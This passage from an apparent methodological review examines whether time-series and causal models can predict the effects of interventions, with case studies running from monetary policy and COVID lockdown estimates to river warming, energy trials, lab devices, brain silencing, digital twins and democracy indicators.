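In *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, Fujiwara and Pagan (2024) accept the theorem and confirm it in their own examples, but they doubt that economists can measure the effects it requires.

They first object that news shocks leave the economist with more shocks than observed series. In their simplest example, she observes only inflation and the interest rate, but three shocks drive them: an oil price shock, a surprise change in policy and an announced one. She cannot recover three separate shocks from two series of forecast errors. Even when Fujiwara and Pagan assumed that she knew the oil shock, a standard VAR did not separate the two policy shocks correctly. They asked how inflation would respond to the oil shock if the bank kept its interest rate fixed. The true rise was 1.99 in the first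 period and 1 in the second, but the estimate from the VAR's shocks was about 0.30 in both.

They also tested the least-squares approximation, in an example where an exact answer needs six policy shocks. Using only two gave the wrong sign from the second period onwards:

| Response of inflation | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| True counterfactual | 0.49 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
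| Approximation with two shocks | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.04 |

An economist can see how far her mixture of shocks is from satisfying the new rule. But as Fujiwara and Pagan point out, she cannot tell how far the resulting inflation path is from the right one unless she already knows it.

Finally, monetary policy may work through credit or confidence as well as the interest rate. When they added a direct effect of this kind to their first example, the method gave −6.5 and −7.6 instead of 1.99 and 1.

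The first objection is weaker than it looks, because McKay and Wolf use outside measurements to identify policy shocks rather than relying on inflation and interest rates alone. Fujiwara and Pagan agree that such measurements could in principle solve the problem, but only under assumptions they find questionable. They estimated the response of inflation to the Romer and Romer shocks in three ways and got quite different curves. The objection about approximation is more serious, and McKay and Wolf themselves say the approximation's accuracy depends on the application.

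In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) examine when measured effects are enough to evaluate a counterfactual. They find that nearly all the published evidence concerns short-lived changes in interest rates. Even the shocks that economists describe as guidance about future policy shift expected rates only briefly. So Caravello and colleagues take the effects of short-lived changes from the data and use models only to extend them to delayed or persistent changes.

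Caravello and colleagues use three groups of models for this. Models in the first group have one typical household, and those in the second have many households with different incomes and savings. In the third group, people who set prices pay less attention to the distant future. All the models can match the measured effects of a short-lived change. The researchers then use them to answer three questions.

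The first question was whether monetary policy could have made the postwar US economy steadier. They found that it could have made output much less volatile, with little effect on the volatility of inflation. The second question was what the Federal Reserve would have done in the recession after 2008 if interest rates could have fallen below zero. A central bank that cared about both inflation and output would have cut rates well below zero. Both answers depend mostly on near-term policy, and using the measured effects alone gave much the same results.

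The models disagreed on the third question, which concerned policy after the summer of 2021, when inflation was rising and forecasts implied that it would persist. In the first two groups of models, the bank could have reduced inflation by promising higher rates later, with little or no short-run loss of output, while in the third group the promise did almost nothing. Every model fits the evidence on short-lived changes, so that evidence cannot settle the disagreement. An earlier version, *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2024), reports large uncertainty about the best path for interest rates in this episode.

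To reconstruct an episode under another policy rule with this approach, an economist needs good forecasts from each date under the old rule, and she needs to know the effects of changing policy. She does not need to know whether oil prices or consumer confidence caused the downturn. Two economists with identical forecasts could still disagree about what would have happened in 2021 under another rule if they disagreed about the effects of policy.

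### Deaths averted by lockdowns

One counterfactual trajectory reached a far wider audience. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated how many deaths governments had prevented in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020. Because most countries tested few people, they worked backwards from deaths to the infections that must have occurred some weeks earlier. Their model allows the reproduction number to change only on the days when a government introduced one of five measures:

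- advice to keep a distance from others
- isolation of people with symptoms
- school closures
- a ban on public events
- a full lockdown

Each measure cuts the reproduction number by the same proportion in every country, except that the last measure in each country also has its own adjustment.

On average, the reproduction number fell from 3.8 to 0.66. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown alone cut it by 81 per cent (75 to 87), and said they could not separate the effects of the other measures. For the counterfactual, they kept each country's reproduction number at its starting value and reran the model. The rerun produced 3.1 million more deaths (2.8 to 3.5 million).

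The 3.1 million deaths on this path are about 0.8 per cent of the 11 countries' roughly 375 million people. If the virus kills around 1 per cent of those it infects, about four fifths of the population would have had to catch it early enough for those deaths to occur by the start of May. That could happen only if people went on meeting one another as usual while hundreds of thousands died around them.

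Flaxman and colleagues call the path "illustrative only". They expected people to become more careful even without government action, which would make the estimate too high, but overwhelmed hospitals would have saved fewer patients, which would make it too low. The published range accounts for neither effect. Public versions of the claim left out these qualifications. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman said it was clear from the model that the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives. *The coronavirus response*, a critical account of such modelling, reports that the Belgian state cited the work in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

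Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the original code and focused on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. Swedish deaths fell anyway, so the model had to attribute the fall to something else. With the extra adjustment for the last measure, it estimated that Sweden's ban on public events had cut transmission by 71 per cent. It estimated that the same kind of ban had cut transmission by less than 2 per cent in the other ten countries.

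Soltesz and colleagues then changed small details in the input. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as its ban on events. It closed high schools and universities but kept schools for younger children open, which may or may not count as closing schools. Each choice changed which measure came last, and each time the model attributed most of the effect to the last measure. They concluded that the measures came too close together, and deaths too long after infections, for the data to show which measure had worked, and that Flaxman and colleagues had mistaken an assumption for a finding.

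In a published reply, Flaxman and colleagues agreed that they should have been more explicit about the large Swedish adjustment, and that explaining Sweden would require more than the dates of official measures. They defended their main result by leaving out one country at a time. Their estimates hardly changed, but without the adjustment, the simpler model's estimates depended heavily on whether Sweden was included. Even the simpler model gave a 76 per cent probability that lockdown was the most effective measure.

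They also tested the model on simulated epidemics in which the effects were known. The simulations covered the 11 countries with the real dates of the measures, and gave one measure an effect of 59 per cent and each of the others 5 per cent. They added another influence on transmission, at a random date, and left it out of the fitted model. Over 20 simulations for each case, the model identified the right measure, so the dates alone do not make the task impossible. But a hidden influence is fairly harmless when its date is random. In March 2020, people and governments were reacting to the same news, so private caution probably increased at about the same time as the lockdowns began. A model that allows changes only on official dates would attribute the effect of that caution to the government's measures.

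Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021, *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*) fitted three models to 14 European countries. The first used only the dates of government measures, as Flaxman and colleagues had. The second, also from Imperial College, used only data on how much people moved around, and the third used both. In the first model, lockdown was the most effective measure for the original 11 countries. In the second, it had little or no benefit because transmission had already fallen by the time it began. In the third, its effect was inconsistent. The second model fitted the data best, but it may hide the effect of lockdown, because lockdowns reduce movement and the model attributes the resulting fall in transmission to movement.

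Other researchers have tried to allow for voluntary caution. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three kinds of method to US data. Methods that did not compare places with and without a measure tended to overstate its effect, because people had also changed their behaviour on their own. Ege, Mellace and Menon (2023), in *The unseen toll*, compared Sweden with a weighted average of other countries, constructed to resemble Sweden before the lockdowns. They estimated that a lockdown could have prevented up to about 4,400 of the 46,554 deaths registered in Sweden between late February and September 2020.

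The Swedish figure and the 3.1 million estimate different effects, so the first does not correct the second. The Swedish figure compares a lockdown with the voluntary caution and milder rules that Sweden had, whereas Flaxman and colleagues compare the full set of measures with no change in behaviour at all. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* that the models estimate the average effect of adding a measure to the others in force at the time. Such an estimate is of little use for predicting the effect of removing every measure at once.

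Estimates from several methods indicate that transmission fell below the level at which an epidemic grows. Estimates of how much of the fall was due to lockdown orders, and of how many people would have died without them, are much less well supported because they depend largely on how a model assumes people would have behaved without the orders.

### Warming a river

In counterfactuals, hydrologists often change an input instead of a policy. They take a river's recorded weather, raise each day's temperature by a few degrees, leave the rainfall unchanged and rerun the model. Neural networks have become the most accurate models of daily river flow, so it matters whether their predictions respond sensibly to warming.

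Sungwook Wi and Scott Steinschneider raised doubts in 2022, using 15 watersheds in California, and ran a sharper test in 2024 with 212 watersheds around the Great Lakes. They did not know the true response to warming, but they knew how it should differ between two estimates of how much water the air could evaporate. One estimate uses temperature alone, and the other uses the energy that reaches the ground. The temperature formula is known to exaggerate drying in a warmer climate, so a sound model should predict less water loss when it receives the energy-based estimate.

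Three conventional models behaved this way. Their average flows fell by 17 to 25 per cent with the temperature formula, but by only 6 to 9 per cent with the energy-based one. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard neural network, predicted the historical flows much better than any of them, but its flows still fell by about 20 per cent with the energy-based estimate.

The likely reason is that warm days in the record are also sunny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaporation is 5 per cent higher on days that are one degree warmer, but that warmth causes only 1 percentage point of the increase and sunshine causes the rest. A network that uses temperature as a sign of sunshine will predict the record well. If we add 4 degrees without more sunshine, it will predict an increase in evaporation of about 20 per cent, when the correct figure is about 4 per cent.

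Building physical limits into the network helped. Wi and Steinschneider found that a version that cannot create or destroy water still did not respond properly to the two estimates. One that also limits evaporation to what the air can take up responded much like the conventional models and still predicted flows better than they did.

Another possible remedy is to train on more varied data, so that a network can learn about a warmer future from places that are already warm. Jean-Luc Martel and colleagues argued for this in 2025 after comparing four conventional models with a network trained on 148 catchments and another trained on about a thousand more, many in climates like those expected later in the first group. They judged the second network the most suitable for studying climate change. But Wi and Steinschneider had also tested a network trained on 531 watersheds across the United States,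 and its predicted flows fell by an implausible 25 per cent with warming. Warm places also tend to be sunny, so adding more of them may not separate the effects of temperature and sunlight.

### Models built to answer "what if"

Researchers train the networks in these studies to predict, then alter their inputs. Some newer models include the causal structure from the start. *DoFlow* (Wu, Xie and Qiu, 2025) describes one that needs a diagram of which variables affect which. For each variable, it trains a network to turn random noise into a value, given the past values of that variable and of its direct causes. To forecast the effect of an intervention, a researcher fixes the chosen variable and follows its effects through the diagram.

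The networks are reversible, so they can also infer the shocks by turning a recorded value back into the noise that would have produced it. DoFlow then changes the chosen variable and runs the networks forwards again with the same noise.

Wu and colleagues scored the model on simulated systems, where the true counterfactual is known. They adapted several established forecasting networks for comparison by training a separate copy for each variable and giving it that variable's direct causes. These are the typical errors for one of the simulated systems:

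| | Ordinary forecasts | Forecasts under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| TiDE | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| DoFlow | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GRU | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| TFT | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| DeepVAR | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The two models with the best ordinary forecasts had about twice DoFlow's error when predicting outcomes under an intervention, and the model with the worst ordinary forecasts ranked second on these predictions. A researcher choosing a model by its ordinary forecasts would have picked TSMixer.

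DoFlow's error for counterfactual paths in the same system was 0.12, smaller than its forecast error because a counterfactual reuses the noise from the record, which is not available when forecasting. The comparison networks could not produce counterfactuals, so there is no score to compare with DoFlow's.

Wu and colleagues also tried the model on real measurements from a hydropower plant. They gave it the failing turbine signals from an actual outage, and it correctly predicted the spikes in the generator signals that followed. This tests the model's forecast given a known cause, but not its prediction of what would have happened without the outage. In a third test, on cancer treatment, they compared predictions with the true growth of each tumour under ten treatment plans, which is possible only with simulated patients.

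DoFlow needs the correct causal diagram, with no hidden common causes and no effects within a single time step. Quarterly data on the interest rate and output may well violate the last condition. DoFlow's counterfactuals also require that increasing the noise term always moves the outcome in the same direction.

Two simple models show why. In the first, a patient's outcome equals the noise, with or without treatment. In the second, it equals the noise without treatment and minus the noise with it. If each noise value is as likely as its negative, both models predict the same distribution of outcomes in treated and untreated patients, and even a randomised trial could not distinguish them. But for an untreated patient whose outcome was 2, the first model gives 2 under treatment and the second gives −2. The assumption rules out the second model, and only knowledge of the disease can justify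 it.

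## Comparison with real interventions

A randomised trial can measure at least the average effect of a treatment. When someone has deliberately changed a real system, researchers can compare the observed effect with the one a model implies, and check whether the models with the best forecasts come closest to the observed effect.

### A trial of electricity prices

The organisation Pecan Street ran a randomised trial among households in Austin, Texas. Households charged more during critical peak demand cut their peak use by 14 per cent. Three other treatments gave households information, in one case with recommendations for saving energy, and had no effect on peak use.

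Prest, Wichman and Palmer (2023), in *RCTs against the Machine*, asked whether forecasts could have produced the same answers. They trained three machine-learning algorithms on consumption before the treatments began and used them to predict what each household would have consumed without treatment. The estimated effect is the change in the gap between the meter reading and this prediction. All three algorithms reproduced the trial's results, even with data from the treated households alone. The algorithms differed in forecast accuracy, but *Can We Use Machine Learning to Predict Energy Savings*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that they differed little in how well they recovered the effects.

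Averaging helps to explain this. Suppose a household would use 3 kilowatt-hours in a peak hour at the normal price, so a 14 per cent cut is 0.42 kilowatt-hours. One algorithm's forecasts are typically off by 0.5 and another's by 1. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, averaging over 2,500 household-hours typically reduces them to about 0.01 and 0.02, so both algorithms estimate the cut accurately. A consistent error does not average out. Critical peaks tend to fall on days of extreme weather, and an algorithm that forecast 0.3 too low on those days would put the cut at 0.12.

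The algorithms also had an easier task than most causal models, because they only had to forecast energy use without the treatment. The meters recorded use with it, so the algorithms did not have to predict how people respond to a price. The data were hourly and covered each household separately, which gave the algorithms plenty of ordinary behaviour to learn from. The treated households also had not chosen their own treatment. In an ordinary energy-saving scheme, the households that sign up may be the ones about to insulate their homes, and comparing their use with the forecasts would wrongly count the savings from insulation as an effect of the scheme.

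Forecasting can therefore support a causal conclusion when the intervention has already happened and the untreated path is predictable. A utility could not have used the same algorithms beforehand to predict what a peak price would save. Machine learning was also unnecessary in this setting, since an ordinary regression on the same data replicated the trial too once Prest and colleagues added comparison households from outside the experiment. Colantoni (2023), in a student paper, tried the approach on monthly data from a water-saving trial in Costa Rica. The forecasts got the sign of the effect right, but a plain linear regression came closer to the trial's result than XGBoost, one of the algorithms from the electricity study.

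### Devices with known causes

Testing a model that does have to predict a response requires a system that researchers can alter at will. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices built for this purpose. One is a small wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The other shines light of adjustable colour through two rotating polarising filters onto sensors. A user can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41. Researchers know which variables affect which from physical laws and randomised experiments, although some outside influences remain, such as the weather, which affects all the barometers at once.

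In one test, Gamella and colleagues used linear regression to predict a light sensor's reading, first from its causes, the colour settings of the light source, and then with more and more of the other variables added. The larger equations predicted better under the original conditions. When the researchers changed settings that affected the extra variables, the larger equations' predictions got worse, while the equation with only the causes was the most stable. This real intervention produced the same pattern as the hypothetical disturbance of the pond in the river example.

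They also ran PCMCI+, a variant of the PCMCI method that searches for causes in time series, on recordings from the wind tunnel. It found few of the true links and did about as well as random guessing, although the data were of the kind it was designed for.

Other researchers have since used the chambers to test time-series foundation models. Several of these models accept a planned future path for a control variable, such as fan power, so a user can predict the effect of changing the plan by subtracting one forecast from another. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) compared these predicted effects with the true effects in the chambers, where the controls had moved in independent random steps. The predicted effect of the intake fan on air pressure was 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect. In the light tunnel, the predicted effect of the red light on a colour sensor was 0.6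 to 0.8 times the true effect.

The two fans sometimes drifted together by chance within a short stretch of record, which can mislead a regression that has to predict what the other fan will do. The foundation models' outputs did not vary with these coincidences. Bai attributes this to the models making little use of the control variables, rather than to careful adjustment for the second fan.

*DoTime* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a network trained on simulated interventions. After a sudden burst from the intake fan, the network's forecast of the new operating level was off by 198 units, compared with 1,265 for a forecast of no change. But the network's forecasts were consistently too low and varied little between cases with different true levels.

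### Benchmarks that score predicted effects

Few real systems allow experiments on demand. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes CausalRivers, with 1,160 measuring stations, as the largest real-world benchmark for methods that search for causal links. Geography shows which stations are downstream of others, but not how much the flow at one station would change if someone opened a sluice above it. Benchmarks that score the size or direction of effects therefore rely mostly on simulation.

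Bai simulated systems in which a third variable affected both the control and the outcome. In one version, the control had no effect on the outcome. When the history came from ordinary observation, the four foundation models tested implied effects between 0.44 and 0.72, on a scale where the control's effect in the main tests was 1. A regression that left out the third variable made a similar error, with an estimate of 0.42. When the control had varied at random in the history, the foundation models correctly implied an effect of zero.

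Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model cannot infer the third variable's influence from a history that omits it. Bai therefore also supplied that variable's past and future values, which are enough for a regression to remove the error entirely. The foundation models removed only part of it or none. The forecasts of one of them, TiRex-2, began to depend on the third variable instead of the control.

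Bai also scored two of the models, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, on simulated tasks from *DoTime*. They made the most accurate forecasts of any method without access to the true process, but they predicted the direction of an effect correctly in only 68 and 67 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for a simple regression that did not adjust for common causes. In *DoTime*'s own experiments, training on interventions raised the share of correct directions by 9 percentage points over a network of the same size trained only on observations.

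By contrast, *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) found that errors in ordinary forecasts and errors in predicted effects tended to rise together. Won simulated machines and other engineering systems, such as a weight on a spring pushed by a varying force, and changed the future input in six ways. Across models and systems, the rank correlation between the two errors was 0.92.

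The design explains much of this. In these systems a varying input drives the output, so the future output is largely a response to that input, and each ordinary forecast also tests the modelled response. The input was random, so no third variable affected both it and the output. Won adds that buildings are different. Indoor temperature can often be forecast from its own past and the weather, so a model may forecast well even if its response to the heating is wrong.

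The best forecasters can get the effects wrong even when the correlation is high. Chronos-2 predicted effects in the right direction but at only 0.33 to 0.80 of their true size. For the weight on a spring, its error was still 57 per cent of the effect with a history of 8,192 observations. A single regression on past values of the output and the input, much like one equation of a VAR, had an error of 2 per cent with 256 observations.

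Won then retrained Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on simulated systems of this kind. With a history of 1,024 observations, its error on the spring fell from 67 to 17 per cent of the effect, but its typical error on ordinary hourly series rose by more than a quarter. Bai avoided most of this loss by also training on series like those in Chronos-2's original training data. The retrained model's forecast errors rose by only 1 to 3 per cent, while the part of its predicted effects that came from the common cause shrank by 52 to 61 per cent. A model can therefore become much better at predicting effects while its forecasting score barely changes.

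### Silencing parts of a brain

Neuroscientists can intervene in a living circuit with optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that a flash switches them on or off. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, such experiments are necessary because recordings alone do not determine a circuit's parameters, even with a complete wiring diagram.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, used recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout for water after a touch on a whisker. They fitted two kinds of network to the activity of 1,500 neurons in six brain areas, with one unit per neuron. In the generic kind, any unit could excite or inhibit any other. In the biologically informed kind, each unit either excited all its targets or inhibited them all (Dale's law), inhibitory units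 connected only to units in their own area, and units fired in discrete spikes, as neurons do.

The generic network matched the recordings better on ordinary trials that neither network had seen, with a mismatch of 0.62 against 0.76, although the margins of error overlap. Sourmpis and colleagues then silenced one area at a time in both networks, during the touch, the delay or the choice, and compared the change in licking with the change in real mice. The generic network's predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average and the biological network's by 16 (p = 0.014). The difference was much larger in simulated circuits with known wiring, where the generic network was off by 48.5 points and the biological network by 7.

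The researchers also removed biological features one at a time and found that Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. This is probably because the experimenters silence an area by stimulating its inhibitory cells with light. A generic network can reproduce ordinary activity even if its counterparts of those cells excite their neighbours or inhibit distant areas, but it will then get the first effect of the light wrong.

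The biological network without spikes matched ordinary trials almost as well as the generic one, at 0.64, and predicted the effects of silencing only slightly less accurately than the version with spikes. The constraints that helped predict the intervention therefore reduced accuracy on ordinary trials very little, but there was no reason to adopt them based on that accuracy alone.

An average error of 16 points is still large. The biological network underestimated the effects of silencing three of the six areas. The researchers had only behavioural data on the effects of silencing in these sessions, so they could not check whether the network's internal activity changed as the brain's did.

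Two studies of the mouse hypothalamus recorded neurons while stimulating or silencing them. Both started from a fitted model that contained a line attractor, a continuous line of states where activity can settle. Qian and colleagues had shown that the real circuit may lack such an attractor even when the fitted model has one. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports that brief inhibition pushed activity off the line, and that activity then returned to the nearest point on it. A model fitted only to undisturbed periods predicted the path activity took after the inhibition.

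An attractor implies this return, but the return does not prove that an attractor exists. Neuron B in the earlier two-neuron example, which copies neuron A, would also return to its usual activity after a push. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* describes a stronger test, in which researchers used the fitted model to choose five neurons and stimulated them with pulses 20 seconds apart. The circuit integrated the pulses, accumulating their effects. A group of neurons that only copied its input would have lost the effect of each pulse almost at once.

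### Refuting a simulated patient

Hospitals record doctors' interventions in detail, but doctors don't choose treatments at random. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) examined what such records can establish about a digital twin, a simulation meant to predict how a real system will respond to actions. They tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

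If doctors gave more fluid to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody recorded, the patients who received a large dose differ from the rest, and their outcomes do not show what would have happened if everyone had received that dose. Cornish and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of such records is not enough to certify a digital twin as correct without a further assumption, usually that no unrecorded variable affected both the treatment and the outcome.

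Records can still refute a twin, because they contain part of the answer. Suppose 70 per cent of a group of patients received a certain dose, and their heart rates averaged 90 beats a minute. Nobody knows what the other 30 per cent would have had on that dose, but suppose it must lie between 60 and 120. The average if everyone had received the dose is then at least

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81

and at most

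0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 120 = 99

If the twin's average is 105, the twin is wrong whatever the doctors' reasons were, but an average of 95 passes the test even though the true figure might be 83. The economist Charles Manski published worst-case bounds of this kind in 1990.

The gap between the bounds is the share of patients who did not receive the dose multiplied by the range of possible values. If 95 per cent had received it, the bounds would be 88.5 and 91.5, and a twin with an average of 93 would fail, even though only 3 beats from the recorded average. With 70 per cent, a twin 8 beats away could pass. Resemblance to the records is therefore a poor guide to whether a twin is right. Cornish and colleagues found this for blood bicarbonate, where the simulation closer to the records failed and the one further away passed.

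Few patients receive exactly the same doses four hours in a row, so bounds for a sequence of treatments would be very wide. Cornish and colleagues therefore derived bounds for narrower groups, defined by patients' condition during the sequence, because patients in similar condition more often receive the same treatment. They also cut off each measurement at its 20th and 80th percentiles so that the range of possible values was known. They tested 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities, with a correction for the number of tests, and rejected at least one hypothesis for 10 of the quantities. Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. For chloride, they rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses, compared with 1 of 46 using Manski's original bounds.

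These tests check the level of each quantity under a treatment, not the treatment's effect. A simulator that slightly underestimated every patient's chloride could fail even if it predicted the effect of fluids correctly, much as a forecast can fail after a mean shifts even though the causal equation is still correct. A rejection helps developers locate errors, and it is valid without any assumption about why the doctors chose a treatment. Passing is weak evidence that the simulator is correct, especially where the bounds are wide.

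### Larger changes and other systems

Most of these studies tested only a few interventions. The mouse study covered six areas and three time windows, and the electricity trial had one kind of price change that worked and three information treatments that did not. That is enough to expose a bad model but a small sample for ranking good ones. A researcher who tests many models on the same few interventions may also find one that fits by luck.

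Experimenters also tend to avoid extreme changes because of cost or safety, so a model may pass tests on familiar settings and fail beyond them. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 37,665 tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with added effects of known size. In each task, the history contains at least one event that changes some controls, and the forecaster has to predict the response to another event, which either repeats an earlier one or moves the controls outside their range in the history.

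The researchers scored each forecaster by how much it reduced the error of a forecast of no change. The reduction was 48 to 85 per cent on repeated events but −7 to 50 per cent on new ones, where a negative score is worse than forecasting no change. Linear regression fell furthest, from 49 to −7 per cent, partly because many of the effects are not proportional to the change in the control. Every kind of model did better with more past events in the history, while events that changed several controls at once were harder to extrapolate to. A test that only repeated past interventions would have missed most of these differences.

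Results also may not carry over from one system to another. The sepsis records come from a single American hospital between 2001 and 2012, and Cornish and colleagues warn that their conclusions could mislead if patients respond differently where doctors use the twin. Gamella and colleagues do not promise that a method that works on their chambers will work on more complex systems. Bai's attempts to repair Chronos-2 show that results can fail to carry over even between the two chambers. The table gives the predicted effect as a multiple of the true one, so 1 would be perfect.

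| | Wind tunnel | Light tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Retrained on simulated interventions | 0.65 to 0.73 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Retrained, with familiar series mixed in | 0.42 to 0.56 | 1.15 to 1.52 |

The same retraining left the predicted effect too small in the wind tunnel and made it too large in the light tunnel. Bai then varied the scale of the simulated training systems, which lowered the light-tunnel figure to between 1.06 and 1.41 but did not correct the weak response in the wind tunnel. Someone who had checked the retrained model only in the light tunnel would have concluded that it exaggerates effects, and would have corrected it in the wrong direction for the wind tunnel.

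## Does a plausible response show that a model is right?

Nobody can assign countries at random to more or less freedom of expression, so political scientists who model democracy cannot compare the effects their models predict with the results of a randomized experiment. Instead, they often ask whether the effects look plausible, for example whether a shock fades gradually and moves other variables in the direction that theory suggests. Economists have long judged models of monetary policy in much the same way.

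### A model of democracy

Zaytsev and colleagues designed their neural model so that researchers could examine its responses as well as its forecasts. Their data are experts' yearly ratings of 16 aspects of democracy, such as freedom of expression, in 139 countries over 35 years.

A neural network first predicts each indicator as a sum of separate contributions from every indicator over the previous eight years. The combined size of one indicator's contributions to another is the score for the link between them. Links are then removed one at a time, the model is re-estimated, and a link is kept only if forecasts become significantly worse without it. This left 166 of the 240 possible links.

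The remaining links go into a second model, which produces the responses:

indicators this year = (G + I) × Λ × indicators last year + e

G holds the weights of the links, and I lets each indicator depend on its own past. Λ holds an "influence parameter" for each indicator, which can change gradually over the years. Suppose the parameter for freedom of expression is 0.9, and its link to fair elections has a weight of 0.1 (both numbers are invented). One extra point for freedom of expression this year then adds 0.9 points to it and 0.09 points to fair elections next year.

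Zaytsev and colleagues compared this model with three others: a VAR with a penalty on large coefficients, a VAR with coefficients that drift over time, and an LSTM. Their model forecast about as well as the two VARs and better than the LSTM. They also simulated a rise in freedom of expression in Albania. The effect faded smoothly in their model. It swung back and forth and changed sign in the LSTM and the VAR with drifting coefficients, and it was erratic in the penalized VAR.

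They argue that a scientifically useful response should change smoothly, fade or persist in line with known mechanisms, and keep its sign "unless substantive reversals are expected". They also consider counterfactual paths a stringent test, because the observed data do not directly constrain them. Erratic responses are suspect here because a one-lag VAR of 16 indicators has 256 coefficients, apart from constants, and errors in estimating them from short records can easily produce swings that no country would experience. Some of the drifting VAR's coefficients for Albania and Mexico were implausibly large.

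Zaytsev and colleagues describe the links as predictive dependencies and treat them as a hypothesis about causes. They offer their comparisons between countries as illustrations.

### Four versions that all pass

To find out which parts of the model mattered, they changed one part at a time and repeated the tests on Albania, Mexico and the United States.

| Version | Links | Forecast error (CRPS) | Countries where the response keeps its sign | Countries where it fades steadily |
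|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 166 | 0.01311 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Links taken from a VAR | 166 | 0.01502 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Influence parameters held constant | 166 | 0.01306 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All links kept | 240 | 0.01323 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The response checks did not distinguish between the four versions, but the forecast error was about 14.5 per cent larger in the version that took its links from a VAR. Shocks also faded more slowly in that version, and Zaytsev and colleagues say that it overestimates their persistence. But nobody knows how long a shock to freedom of expression lasts in Albania, so calling the slower response an overestimate assumes that the full model is right. Zaytsev and colleagues advise reading these results as a sensitivity analysis, because the links and the influence parameters enter the model as a product.

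Zaytsev and colleagues do not explain why every version passed the sign check, but a reason can be inferred from their equations. A link's score adds up the sizes of contributions, which cannot be negative, so the weights in G should be zero or positive. If the influence parameters are also zero or positive, so is every number in the matrix that carries one year's indicators into the next. The response after several years is a product of such matrices, so it cannot contain negative numbers either. Under these conditions, a rise in one indicator cannot lower any indicator in any later year.

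The same reasoning covers the other three versions. The paper's method for taking links from a VAR ignores the signs of the coefficients, the average of positive influence parameters is positive, and keeping all the links only adds more positive weights. The paper does not state that every influence parameter is positive, but those for Albania settle near 1. If all countries' parameters are positive, the sign check could not have failed, and the robustness tests add nothing on this point. In those tests, the responses kept their signs under six different amounts of smoothing over time and in a longer panel of 89 countries over 75 years. The rival VARs can have negative coefficients, so they could fail the check.

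The steady fading is not guaranteed in the same way. Suppose two indicators each have an influence parameter of 0.9 and are linked in both directions with a weight of 0.1. After a one-point shock to one of them, its own response over the next three years is 0.90, 0.82 and 0.75. The other indicator's response is 0.09, 0.16 and 0.22, and keeps rising for about 15 years. A model could therefore fail a check for steady fading. But Zaytsev and colleagues excluded link structures that produced highly unstable or noisy dynamics before the main analysis, so some of the smoothness may result from that selection.

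A model that cannot produce a negative response will be wrong wherever the true effect is negative. For instance, a government that loses control of the press might increase its control of the courts. Zaytsev and colleagues themselves write that influences in political systems may reverse as conditions change.

### A smooth response can be the wrong one

Some systems really do overshoot. Suppose a quantity follows the rule

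y now = 1.2 × y one step ago − 0.8 × y two steps ago + e

where e is random noise with a variance of 1. Investment might behave a little like this if firms build too many factories in a boom and then cut back. A researcher who assumes that only the last value matters will estimate, given enough data, that y keeps two thirds of its value from one step to the next. The two equations respond to a one-unit shock as follows:

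| Steps after the shock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True response | 1 | 1.20 | 0.64 | −0.19 | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.29 |
| One-lag model | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

A check that the response is smooth and never changes sign accepts the wrong model and rejects the true one. Forecasts would easily identify the true model in this case, because its one-step error variance is 1, compared with 2.78 for the wrong model.

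The swings in the rival democracy models may well have been noise. But a researcher cannot tell a real reversal from a spurious one by how it looks, so she needs to know whether the system can overshoot before she counts a reversal against a model.

### The price puzzle

Economists expect prices to fall, or at least to rise more slowly, after a central bank raises interest rates. Christopher Sims's *Interpreting the macroeconomic time series facts. The effects of monetary policy* (1992) found that increases in interest rates tended to predict high inflation in data from several countries, a result that became known as the price puzzle. *Occasionally Misspecified* (2023) reproduces it on US data from 1960 to 2000, using a three-variable VAR like Stock and Watson's.

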